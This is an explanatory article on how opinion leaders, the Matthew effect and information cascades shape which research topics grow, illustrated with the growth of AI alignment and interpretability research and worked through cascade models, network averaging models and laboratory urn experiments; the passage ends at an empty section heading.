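# Opinion leaders, the Matthew effect and bandwagons in science and AI alignment research

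## What are opinion leaders, the Matthew effect and scientific bandwagons?

Research topics sometimes grow very fast, and the growth often seems to begin with a few well-known people. One example comes from AI alignment research, the work on making AI systems, including very capable ones, do what their developers and users intend. The example is interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post with a table of organisations and their founding dates, lists Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, under interpretability with a founding date of 2021. Nine more groups in the same category opened between 2022 and 2024, and together they had about 80 full-time staff by 2025. These dates are consistent with a prominent laboratory drawing the others in, but also with many people deciding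 independently to study the inner workings of language models because the models had become important.

### Waves and bandwagons

A wave is a rapid rise in the papers, people and money devoted to one research topic, whatever the cause. A bandwagon is a wave that grows partly because researchers follow one another. If a hundred laboratories independently examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion, this would be a wave but not a bandwagon, although a graph of publications would look the same for both.

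Scientists have long complained of bandwagons, and even a good topic can become one if it attracts more followers than the evidence so far justifies. In *The Bandwagon* (1956), the mathematician Claude Shannon applied the word to information theory, which he had founded eight years earlier. Researchers in biology, psychology, linguistics and economics had taken up his ideas, partly, he thought, because of publicity, the subject's novelty and its links with fashionable fields such as computing. He feared that its "somewhat artificial prosperity" might collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words did not solve their problems. He still expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but he wanted researchers to test each application by experiment and to publish fewer and better papers.

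The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a later case through interviews and observation in cancer laboratories up to 1986. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) traces the spread of the theory that normal genes in the cell can turn into cancer-causing "oncogenes". The US National Institutes of Health supported 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987, though some of the early growth may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983. Fujimura defines a bandwagon as many people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach, which by itself describes a wave. Her case is also a bandwagon in the narrower sense because she found a "snowball effect", in which early commitments made later ones easier. By 1984, she writes, researchers "climbed on primarily because it was a bandwagon".

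She attributes much of the earlier growth to tools. Oncogene researchers offered other laboratories a theory of cancer together with standard methods for manipulating DNA, which turned a vague question into projects that an ordinary laboratory could finish. This mattered because scientists had to show results quickly to keep their grants. So a topic may spread because someone, not necessarily famous, has made it easy to work on.

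### Opinion leaders and unequal recognition

The idea of the opinion leader comes from research on voters and consumers. Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues interviewed voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign and found that they mentioned conversations more often than radio or newspapers as an influence on their vote. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the finding in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of women in Decatur, Illinois. They described a two-step flow of communication, in which ideas pass from the mass media to opinion leaders, a minority who pay close attention, and from them to other people by word of mouth.

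An opinion leader is someone whose choices or statements change what many others in a group do. In Decatur this was often a friend or relative, and the woman others consulted about films was not necessarily the one they consulted about politics. Research fields have a rough counterpart to the two steps. Nobody can read every paper, so many researchers learn what is worth reading from a supervisor, a colleague or a few authors they trust. Who those few are depends partly on status, a researcher's standing among peers, which may not match the quality of the work at hand.

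In 1968, the sociologist Robert K. Merton named the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists get more credit and visibility than lesser-known scientists for comparable work. He took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much receive more.

Cumulative advantage is a process in which success makes later success more likely, so small early differences grow. For example, if one of two equally able scientists happens to win an early grant, that scientist can hire students whose results help win the next grant.

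### The simple information cascade

These ideas explain who gets noticed, but not why a sensible person would set aside her own judgement and copy someone else. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that copying can be rational even when nobody in the group has special standing.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to take up a new topic, which at the start is equally likely to be worth the effort or not. Each researcher has private evidence about the topic's worth, called a signal, such as a small pilot experiment or a hunch from related work. The signal is correct with probability p, its accuracy, which is above one half and the same for everyone. Researchers see what the earlier ones chose, but not their signals.

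Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, are a useful measure of evidence. For a signal that is right 70% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The log-odds of independent signals add, with a minus sign for signals that point the other way. Two favourable signals give 1.69, or a probability of 84%, and two that disagree give zero.

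The first three researchers are Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it. Bob sees her choice and can deduce her signal. If his own signal matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out, and in the model he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob have both taken up the topic, and that Carol's signal is unfavourable. Ann's choice adds 0.85 to the log-odds that the topic is good and Carol's signal subtracts 0.85, so the two cancel and only Bob's choice is left. Bob's choice is weaker evidence than a signal, because he may have tossed a coin. If the topic is good, he joins Ann with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is 85% when p is 0.7. If it is bad, he joins her with probability (1 − p) + p/2, which is 65%. His choice therefore adds about 0.27 to the log-odds, and Carol should put the probability that the topic is good at (p +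 1)/3, or 57%. This is above one half whenever p is, so she joins despite her own signal.

Carol would also have joined with a favourable signal, so Dan, who comes fourth, learns nothing from her choice. He has the same evidence from earlier choices that she had and makes the same decision, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices regardless of their own private signals, so their choices add no new evidence.

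If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol can infer that their signals were opposed. She ignores both and relies on her own signal, as Ann did, and the process starts again. Each pair of choices fails to start a cascade with probability p(1 − p), which is 21% when p is 0.7, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten choices is about one in 2,500.

A cascade can settle on the wrong answer. The first two researchers both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5% in the example, and both choose rightly with probability p(1 + p)/2, or 59.5%. Since split pairs only restart the process, the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

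(2 − p)(1 − p) / (2(p² − p + 1))

For p = 0.7 this is about 25%. The same calculation for other accuracies gives the following.

| Accuracy of each private signal | Chance of error when deciding alone | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Watching others helps a little, but far less than pooling signals would. If eleven people whose signals were each right 70% of the time pooled them and took the majority view, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. With enough people the pooled error would approach zero, whereas the cascade's error stays at 25% however many join. The order of arrival also matters. Everybody joins if two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, and nobody joins if the order is reversed.

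A cascade is also easy to break. Suppose that after Ann and Bob have joined, somebody publishes an unfavourable result about as reliable as one private signal. The evidence for the topic falls from +1.12 to +0.27, so the next researcher will refuse if her own signal is unfavourable. Shannon worried about this kind of collapse, though he gave a different reason for it.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the work that followed the original cascade model, compares groups whose members see only one another's choices with groups whose members also see the private information behind those choices. In the second case, the group almost surely finds the right answer in the end. Scientists are closer to this case than shoppers or investors are, because they publish results and reasons. However, they rarely publish abandoned pilots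 or the hunches that made them pick a project, and at the start of a wave of interest there may be little else to go on. The survey also points out that cascades depend on coarse choices. When people can adjust their commitment by small degrees, their actions usually keep revealing some of what they know. A doctoral student who must choose one thesis topic faces a coarser choice than a large laboratory that can move two people out of fifty.

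### The alignment field

Alignment research is a small field, and researchers disagree about what counts as part of it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the wider field of AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates come from staff pages, LinkedIn and guesswork, and one commenter argued from past revisions that the technical number might be 50% higher, or even double. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, in *PSA*, a forum post of June 2026, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems; a commenter who also counted work on present models put direct alignment research at a few hundred people. Alignment researchers work at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment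 Research Center, universities, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Many of them publish on forums as well as in papers. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 707 preprints; most researchers had written fewer than five, and a handful more than 60. The study also noted that the field lacks a unifying paradigm, which is much of the reason a topic's worth is hard to judge early. The work ultimately concerns systems far more capable than those researchers can test, and they disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will carry over to such systems.

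If private signals about a new alignment topic are as weak as this suggests, the top rows of the table apply. When researchers whose signals are right 55% of the time copy one another, they are wrong 43% of the time, only slightly less often than if each had decided alone, but they will look like a field in agreement.

### Why people follow

The cascade model assumes that everyone is equally well informed and that nobody benefits merely because others make the same choice. In practice, people often follow a particular person, and they might do so for at least three reasons.

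An opinion leader may know more than the people who follow her. A senior researcher has seen many projects fail, and one inside a leading laboratory may have results that outsiders lack. A commenter on *PSA* made this point about laboratory staff, but added that their incentives could bias their judgement. When an opinion leader knows more, her choice is better evidence than a stranger's. Economists call her a fashion leader if she also chooses early.

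A scientist may also follow others because it benefits her, whether or not she is right. Fujimura describes scientists who needed publishable results within a few years and found methods, money and an audience in a growing topic. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that people's behaviour can converge without any learning when the rewards of an action depend on how many others take it. A student may privately doubt a topic and still choose it because it has more supervisors and jobs.

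Her work may also be more visible, and people can only take up topics they have heard of. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, another forum post, suggests that something similar happens in alignment, where people copy those who show signs of success, such as wealth, confidence and a growing circle of allies. According to the post, interpretability researchers show more of these signs than the older, more mathematical school. This is one person's impression, and the post offers no data to support it.

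People usually follow an opinion leader for a mix of reasons, but each reason would lead them to change course under different circumstances. Followers who trusted the leader's knowledge should reconsider if they learn that she picked the topic on a whim. Those who came for the jobs will stay as long as there are jobs. Someone who joined because hers was the only paper he had read might have worked on something else if he had come across a different paper that week.

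## How can one slightly better-informed researcher set off a cascade?

In the simple cascade, everyone's private signal is equally accurate, and copying starts only after two choices agree. If the first researcher to choose is better informed than the others, and they know it, her choice alone is enough to start the copying. In the fashion-leader model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, this is true however small her advantage is.

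### A leader who is slightly better

Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan again decide in turn whether to take up a topic that is as likely to be good as bad. Ann's signal is now right 71% of the time, and everyone else's 70%.

Ann follows her signal, so Bob can deduce it from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, he has to weigh her 71% signal against his 70% one. Hers is worth 0.90 in log-odds and his is worth 0.85, so she has about a 51% chance of being right. Since he has only two options, copying her is the better choice.

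Bob copies Ann whatever his own signal is, so Carol learns nothing from his choice. If Ann's and Bob's signals were equally accurate, he would sometimes have gone against her, and his choice would have been evidence about his signal. Like Bob, Carol has only Ann's choice and a 70% signal of her own to go on, so she copies Ann too, as do Dan and everyone after him. A thousand researchers may end up working on the topic because of Ann's signal alone, and they are right only if she is.

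The argument works for any accuracies above one half, as long as Ann's is the highest. The log-odds of a signal rise with its accuracy, so no other researcher's contrary signal can outweigh hers.

Bikhchandani and colleagues advise people who want to spread an innovation, such as a better sanitary method in a village, to persuade the best-informed person who decides early. They also warn historians that it can be futile to look for grand causes when a chance early choice settles what everyone does.

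### Why a slightly worse leader helps

Suppose instead that Ann's signal is right 69% of the time. Bob's signal is now stronger than hers, so he follows it even when the two conflict. His choice therefore reveals his signal, and Carol can learn from two signals instead of one.

To find how often late followers are right, let p be the followers' accuracy. Suppose Ann's accuracy differs from p by enough to affect who copies whom, but too little to affect the probabilities. There are three cases.

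Ann and Bob are both right with probability p². In that case, Carol copies them whatever her own signal is, and everyone after her is right too.

They are both wrong with probability (1 − p)², and everyone after them is wrong.

Ann and Bob disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and each is right in half of these cases. Their signals almost cancel, but the evidence slightly favours Bob's side because Ann's signal is weaker. Carol's own signal easily outweighs this difference, so she follows it. If she sides with Bob, the evidence for his side is slightly stronger than one ordinary signal, so Dan copies them and starts a cascade. If she sides with Ann, the evidence for that side is slightly weaker than one ordinary signal, so Dan still follows his own. If Dan also sides with Ann, a cascade starts on her side. If he doesn't, the evidence again slightly favours Bob's side, and the next researcher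 is in Carol's position.

Bob's side therefore needs one more supporter to start a cascade, while Ann's side needs two in a row. If Bob is right, the chance x that the cascade is correct satisfies x = p + (1 − p)p·x, which gives x = p / (1 − p + p²), or 89% when p is 0.7. If Ann is right, the chance y that the cascade is correct satisfies y = p² + p(1 − p)·y, which gives y = p² / (1 − p + p²), or 62% for the same p.

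Adding up the cases, late followers are right with probability

p² + p(1 − p)(p² + p) / (1 − p + p²)

For p = 0.7 this is 0.49 + 0.21 × 1.19 / 0.79, or about 81%. With a leader whose accuracy was just above 70%, they were right only about 70% of the time. The table compares the two leaders with the simple model, in which everyone is equally accurate and undecided people toss a coin.

| Accuracy of each follower | Late followers right, leader slightly better | Late followers right, all equally accurate | Late followers right, leader slightly worse |
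|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

The worse leader helps because she leaves Bob with a reason to use his own evidence. Her signal is almost as good as the better leader's, and the group gains at least one more signal. If followers are right 70% of the time, latecomers do better behind a leader who is right 69% of the time than behind one who is right 80% of the time. Bob is right about 70% of the time whether his leader is slightly worse or slightly better than he is. Only the people behind him benefit from the worse leader, and he has no reason to ignore a better-informed one for their sake.

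Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that society may do best when the best-informed people decide last, but they find it hard to see how this order would arise by itself. Someone has to impose it, as the head of a laboratory does when she asks her students for their opinions before giving her own. The gain may be small in a field whose early signals are poor. In the top rows of the table, where each signal is right 55% of the time, replacing a slightly better leader with a slightly worse one raises the accuracy of latecomers by only three percentage points.

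The result also depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must know who is better informed, and people must either take up the topic or not, with nothing in between. Followers' signals must all be equally strong. If a few followers sometimes had overwhelming evidence, they would act on it whatever Ann did. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that a completely decisive first mover is "often unrealistic", and expect that she would instead have disproportionate influence in a more general model.

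### When a latecomer can break a cascade

A well-informed researcher may also arrive late. Suppose that everyone so far has been 70% accurate, and that Ann and Bob have both taken up the topic. As in the simple model, their choices make the topic about 75% likely to be good. A newcomer with an unfavourable signal will stay out only if her signal is more accurate than that. If it is 74% accurate, it is better than the signal of anyone before her, but she still joins, and nobody learns that her signal was unfavourable.

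Suppose a slightly better-informed researcher's signal is right 80% of the time. If it is unfavourable, it gives 1.39 in log-odds against the topic, while Ann's and Bob's choices give 1.12 in favour, so she doesn't join. The next ordinary researcher sees that the evidence is now slightly against the topic and goes back to using his own signal. This happens whether two people or two hundred joined before her, because everybody after Bob was copying and so added no evidence.

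A latecomer can break a cascade among equally accurate people if her signal is more likely to be right than the cascade is (third column of the table). When their signals are right 55% of the time, the cascade is right only 57% of the time, so a latecomer who is only slightly better informed can break it. A cascade behind a fashion leader is weaker still, because it contains no evidence except the leader's signal. If Ann is the leader and is right 71% of the time, a latecomer who is right 72% of the time will go against the cascade when her own signal points the other way.

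### Choosing when to choose

In these models people choose in a fixed order, but researchers can often wait to see what others choose. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued informally that the best-informed person loses least by choosing early. If one researcher is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one can raise her accuracy to 80% by waiting and copying the stronger one. The stronger one gains nothing by waiting, because the weaker one's choice could never change her mind.

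Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, turned this idea into a model. People choose both what to do and when to do it, and each knows how good her own information is but not how good other people's is. At first they all wait in case someone better informed is about to act. But delay reduces their payoff, and the longer nobody acts, the less likely it is that anyone has very strong evidence. Eventually the best-informed person moves, and the others immediately follow. She moves first because she has the least to gain from waiting, whereas in the original model the leader simply happened to come first.

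Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, reworked Zhang's model and found that people still delay, but a cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. In a related model, Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, found that herding can make investment collapse when people can react to one another very quickly, and that beyond a certain point, enlarging the group only adds people who wait. If research fields work like this, a field that grows from fifty people to five hundred won't have ten times as many pioneers.

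In Wagner's (2018) model, the time someone is willing to wait before investing is a noisy signal to others of what she knows. If a senior researcher has known about a topic for three years and has not worked on it, her inaction is some evidence against it.

In these models, junior researchers hold back from a new topic until someone who seems to know more commits to it, then join within a short time of one another. An observer would see a quiet period and then a wave, even if no new result came out when the wave began. A doctoral student who has to name a thesis topic in her first year can't wait that long. If no senior researcher has committed yet, she must rely on her own signal, and other researchers learn something from her choice.

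In these models, however, a senior researcher differs from others only in having better information. In practice she may also have a laboratory, grants and students committed to another topic, which makes it harder for her to switch early. A student with little to abandon might well switch first, even if he knows less.

### Copying to protect a reputation

In the cases so far, everybody wants to choose the better topic. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers instead want the labour market to think they are good at choosing. Scharfstein and Stein showed that such managers may imitate others and ignore substantial information of their own. This can be rational for the managers, although it is inefficient for society.

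In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Each receives a signal about the investment, which is informative if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. Employers see what both managers did and how the investment turned out, then revise their opinion of them. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same evidence.

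This example uses researchers in place of managers. Ann and Bob are each equally likely to be smart or dumb. A smart researcher's signal is right 90% of the time and a dumb one's 50%, so the average is 70%, as before. If both are smart, they receive the same signal. Ann has taken up the topic and Bob's signal is unfavourable, so he thinks the topic is equally likely to be good or bad. If evaluators infer his signal from his choice, they will assign the following probabilities to his being smart.

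| Bob's choice | If he turns out to be right | If he turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ann's | 66% | 33% |
| Different from Ann's | 60% | 7% |

If he and Ann are wrong together, evaluators may conclude that the evidence would have misled a smart researcher too. If he is wrong alone, they will probably conclude that his signal was noise. On average, he can expect evaluators to give him a 50% chance of being smart if he copies Ann and a 33% chance if he doesn't. He would copy her even if he thought the topic had only a one-in-three chance of being good, because the break-even point is 31%. Evaluators who understand his position will learn nothing when he joins, but he still has to worry about what they would conclude if he refused.

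Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result needed smart people to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. If smart researchers' signals were independent in the example, evaluators would judge Bob 64% likely to be smart if he turned out right and 17% likely if he turned out wrong, whatever Ann had done. He would therefore pick the option that was more likely to be right. With an unfavourable signal he would be exactly undecided, but only because the topic started with even odds. With slightly better starting odds, he would have followed Ann. Ottaviani and Sørensen also proved that such herding is certain to occur in a long enough sequence, whatever the initial odds.

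Like the cascade model, this model predicts that junior researchers will join a topic that others have already chosen, but the two models differ in what the juniors privately believe. A student in an information cascade thinks, given what she has seen, that the topic is the better choice, and would say so in an anonymous survey. A student protecting her reputation may think the topic will probably fail. Her evaluators could weaken this motive by judging her reasoning and the quality of her work instead of whether the topic succeeded.

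### What people do in the laboratory

It is hard to test any of this in the field. Devenow and Welch (1996), in a review of herding in finance, mention that people may herd when choosing research topics, but they caution that investors who buy the same stocks might simply have received the same information. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues point out in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that the theory lets undecided people copy or not as they please, so if an observer can't see the private signals, any sequence of choices is compatible with it. Economists have therefore tested the theory in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows everyone's signal.

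Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had subjects guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each subject privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses agreed, later subjects usually followed them, as the theory predicts. But each sequence had only six people, and according to Goeree and colleagues, subjects whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

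These deviations had large effects in longer sequences. Goeree and colleagues ran the experiment with students at Caltech and UCLA, in sequences of 20 or 40 people whose signals were right five-ninths or two-thirds of the time. A cascade formed in every sequence, but it lasted to the end in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. In the other sequences, people broke cascades, often several times. Of those who broke a cascade, 84% had a signal that contradicted it, so later subjects could learn from a break. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct about 21% of the time, whereas a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. As a result, cascades late in a sequence were right more often than early ones.

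Cascades lasted much more often when signals were more accurate. They lasted in 5 of 172 sequences when signals were right five-ninths of the time, and in 20 of 150 when they were right two-thirds of the time. In one extra session with signals that were right three-quarters of the time, they lasted in 28 of 30. These results suggest that if early signals about a new research topic are poor, people who copy only to learn will produce short bursts of interest. A wave that continues for years is then more likely to have other support, such as good methods, jobs or real results.

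*Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) tested, with 96 students in Strasbourg, whether people follow a cascade when they know more than those they are watching. In each group, nine students guessed in turn, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Seven others had signals that were right four-fifths of the time, and each saw between two and eight of these guesses before making their own. In theory, the better-informed students should always have followed their own signals, however many people had guessed the opposite. When their signals contradicted a cascade, they did so only about a third of the time. They usually followed their own signals when the opposite guess led by only two, but did so less than one time in six once the lead reached four.

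Their behaviour was more reasonable than the blind copying it resembles. In theory, a cascade's later guesses carry no information, but in the experiment they carried some, because the less-informed students didn't always copy either. One can estimate how much by applying Bayes' rule to the less-informed students' copying rates, assuming that nobody went against both the run and their own signal. Urn A started with a 55% chance of being the right one, and a run of four guesses for A raised it to about 82%. A contrary signal that is right 80% of the time almost cancels this, so following the run was close to an even bet.

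The students gave too much weight to long runs of identical guesses. In half of the sessions, Koessler and colleagues paid them to state their beliefs. As a run grew, these beliefs rose almost as fast as if everyone had followed their own signal, in which case four guesses of urn A would have made A 95% likely. About 97% of the students' guesses matched their stated beliefs. They were thinking about the evidence, but they counted copied guesses as independent opinions.

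The less-informed students provide a rough test of whether a slight advantage is enough to make someone a fashion leader. Because urn A was slightly more likely from the start, a single guess for A should have set off a cascade. A student who saw that guess and drew a contrary ball should have judged A 55% likely and copied, much as Bob copies Ann at 51%. Only 24% of these students copied. When two guesses pointed the same way, 64% copied, and when the lead reached seven guesses, everyone did. These results count against the prediction that a tiny advantage makes one person decisive, at least among students guessing about urns. If researchers behave similarly, a leader's choice will sway many more people once a few others have visibly joined her, even if those few were only copying.

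Other evidence also suggests that people rely too much on their own signals when they have little evidence from others. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from 13 such experiments and found that when copying others was the better choice, people usually stuck to their own signal. On average, they gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong were better than about two to one, though anything better than even odds should have been enough.

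Experience seems to help people judge whom to copy, but it doesn't stop them from copying. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, ran the urn experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and found that they judged the quality of the public evidence better than students did. But Bikhchandani and colleagues report in their survey that the professionals sometimes followed others' wrong choices instead of their own signals.

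In these experiments, nobody's career depended on agreeing with the others, and people knew exactly how accurate everyone's signals were. None of the experiments put a visibly better-informed person first, which would directly test the fashion-leader model. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, came closer to career pressures. They repeated the basic experiment and also ran a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the group, modelled on proceedings in which people have an incentive to write reports that match other people's. They observed substantial cascades. A student whose examiners all work on the popular topic has a similar incentive to agree.

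## Can a few people move a whole field, or must the field be ready?

In the models and experiments described so far, people choose once, in turn, and usually see every earlier choice. But researchers talk for years, change their minds gradually and listen to only some of their colleagues, and many often listen to the same few. Economists have found that when attention is this uneven, a few people can decide what everyone ends up believing. Other researchers, who study how new behaviour spreads from person to person, doubt that such people matter as much as they seem to.

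### Repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of opinions in a network. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) introduces it with the adage that you are the average of the five people you spend the most time with.

Each person starts with an opinion expressed as a number, such as how promising a research topic is on a scale from 0 to 100. In every round he replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions he listens to, which may include his own. If T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and p_j(t) is j's opinion after t rounds, the rule is

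p_i(t) = Σ_j T_ij · p_j(t − 1)

Each person's weights add up to one and never change. If everyone hears everyone else at least indirectly, all opinions converge on a single number, except in some networks where they swing back and forth forever. This number is a weighted average of people's starting opinions, and the weight on each person's starting opinion is her influence weight.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, use the fact that influence weights depend on one another. To find a person's influence weight, take everyone who listens to her, multiply each one's influence weight by the weight he gives her, and add up the results:

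s_j = Σ_i s_i · T_ij

The attention of one influential person can therefore be worth more than that of ten people nobody listens to. Google's PageRank ranks web pages by a similar calculation, using links instead of attention.

Suppose a field consists of one leader and any number of followers. Each follower gives half his weight to the leader and half to himself. The leader gives 90% of her weight to herself and divides the other 10% equally among the followers. If her influence weight is s, the followers together have 1 − s, so

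s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s)

This gives s = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The number of followers does not appear in the equation, so even ten thousand of them would share the remaining 17%.

If the leader first rates a topic at 80 and the followers rate it at 50 on average, her rating falls to 77 after one round and their average rises to 65. After two rounds she is at 75.8 and they are at 71, and everyone eventually settles at 75. If the leader and a hundred followers had given all their initial opinions equal weight, they would have settled at about 50.

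The effective number of independent opinions shows how much accuracy the group has lost. It is how many independent, equally good opinions you would have to average to match the accuracy of the group's final opinion. When the initial opinions are independent and equally reliable, it equals one divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. The leader's squared weight is about 0.69, and the followers' squares add almost nothing when there are many of them, so the effective number is about 1.4. Even if thousands of researchers agree, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion.

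The table shows how this changes with the weights, for a field with thousands of followers.

| Weight each follower gives the leader | Weight the leader gives all followers together | Leader's influence weight | Effective number of independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 36 |

The first two rows give the same result because only the ratio of the two weights matters. Followers who barely listen to the leader still end up with her opinion if she listens to them even less, because her small pull on them adds up over many rounds. A leader can reduce her own influence by listening more to her followers.

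The leader's influence would do no harm if her opinion were reliable enough to deserve it. A weight of 83% in a field with a hundred followers would be justified only if her initial opinion were as reliable as the average of 500 independent followers' opinions. A senior researcher may know more than a student, but her opinion is unlikely to be that reliable.

### When a large group reaches the truth

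Golub and Jackson considered a group that averages in this way, where each person's initial opinion is the true value plus an independent error that is zero on average. They proved that, as the group grows, its final opinion gets arbitrarily close to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. Independent errors cancel out in a large group unless one person's error keeps a fixed share of the total.

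When attention is mutual and everyone divides it equally among their contacts, a person's influence weight is their number of contacts divided by the total for everyone in the group. In this case the group fails only if someone's contacts remain a fixed share of that total however large the group becomes. Without these restrictions it can fail in other ways, such as when everyone outside a small subgroup gives its members at least a fixed share of attention, even indirectly.

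The most influential person need not be the most visible. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives most of his weight to the person before him and the rest to the person after him. If the split is 90% to 10%, and the first person gives 90% to herself, her influence weight in a long line is about 89%, although only the second person listens to her directly. In a research field, this person might be a little-known adviser whom one famous scientist trusts.

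A group can agree quickly and still be wrong. If everyone listens to a single person, they all agree after one round but have learned only what she knew. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that when people give more weight to popular colleagues, they may agree sooner but be less accurate.

Golub and Jackson acknowledge that fixed weights are a rigid assumption. Real followers might stop listening to a leader who never changes her mind, and if most did, the group could still learn well.

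### Counting the same opinion twice

If people's errors follow a bell curve and each person's opinion is weighted by how reliable they are, the first round of averaging gives the best possible estimate. It is a mistake to keep averaging in the same way after that.

Suppose Ann rates a topic at 80, and Bob and Carol each rate it at 50. All three are equally reliable. Ann listens only to herself, while Bob and Carol weigh all three opinions equally. After one round Bob and Carol are both at 60, which is the correct average. In the next round Bob hears 80 from Ann again and 60 from Carol, and moves to 67. He has learned nothing new, because his own 60 and Carol's both already include Ann's opinion. A round later he and Carol are at 71, and if they go on talking they will approach 80.

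DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. For example, a researcher who hears a senior colleague's opinion in a talk, then from his supervisor and then from a friend may think that three people agree when two of them are only passing it on. They show that this bias makes a person's influence depend on how well connected she is as well as how accurate.

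People seem to have trouble allowing for repetition. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which subjects in three-person networks handled simple cases fairly well but did worse with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. The Strasbourg students who counted copied guesses as independent opinions made a similar error.

Order matters more when naive people choose only once. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), people choose in sequence without accounting for the fact that others may have copied, so the early ones have undue influence on everyone who follows. Such a group can settle on the wrong answer even in networks where repeated averaging would lead it to the right one.

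### The royal family

Researchers can also learn from how their colleagues' projects turn out. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, modelled people who repeatedly choose between actions and see both their own results and their neighbours'. In a connected society everyone eventually does equally well, and if the actions differ in value, everyone chooses the same one, though it may not be the best. This can happen when everybody watches the same small group, which Bala and Goyal call a "royal family".

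Suppose everyone in a field watches the same three famous laboratories, and each laboratory tries a new method once. A good method succeeds in 70% of projects and a bad one in 30%, and at first the method is equally likely to be good or bad. If all three laboratories fail, even a researcher who has seen two successes elsewhere will put the chance that the method is good at only 30%. If nobody has seen more than two successes, everyone gives up the method, and then nobody produces the results that would show the mistake. A good method fails in all three laboratories 2.7% of the time, whether the field has fifty people or five thousand. If researchers had watched different laboratories, some would probably have seen successes and carried on.

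An earlier version of the paper, *Learning from Neighbors*, identifies local independence as a remedy, meaning roughly that enough people learn from separate circles of colleagues. One stubborn optimist in such a circle may be enough. If she keeps using a good method, her neighbours see that it works and adopt it, and then their neighbours do too.

Even people who reason correctly and plan ahead may fail to learn the truth if private signals are never overwhelmingly strong. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed this with a network that has a royal family, where each person watches a limited number of others and everyone is connected at least indirectly.

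Daron Acemoglu, Munther Dahleh, Ilan Lobel and Asuman Ozdaglar reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2011. In their model, people choose once, in a fixed order, and each sees a random selection of earlier choices. A finite group is excessively influential if it supplies all the information that an unlimited number of other people get from watching others. Such a group prevents learning. If no such group exists and private signals can sometimes be arbitrarily strong, late choosers become almost certain to choose correctly.

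This condition is much harder for a leader to violate than Golub and Jackson's. In their model, she can mislead everyone if each person gives her even some attention, whereas people who reason correctly can hear her constantly and still learn the truth if they have other sources. So the harm a prominent researcher does depends on whether her followers also read people who have not read her.

### A critical mass of easily influenced people

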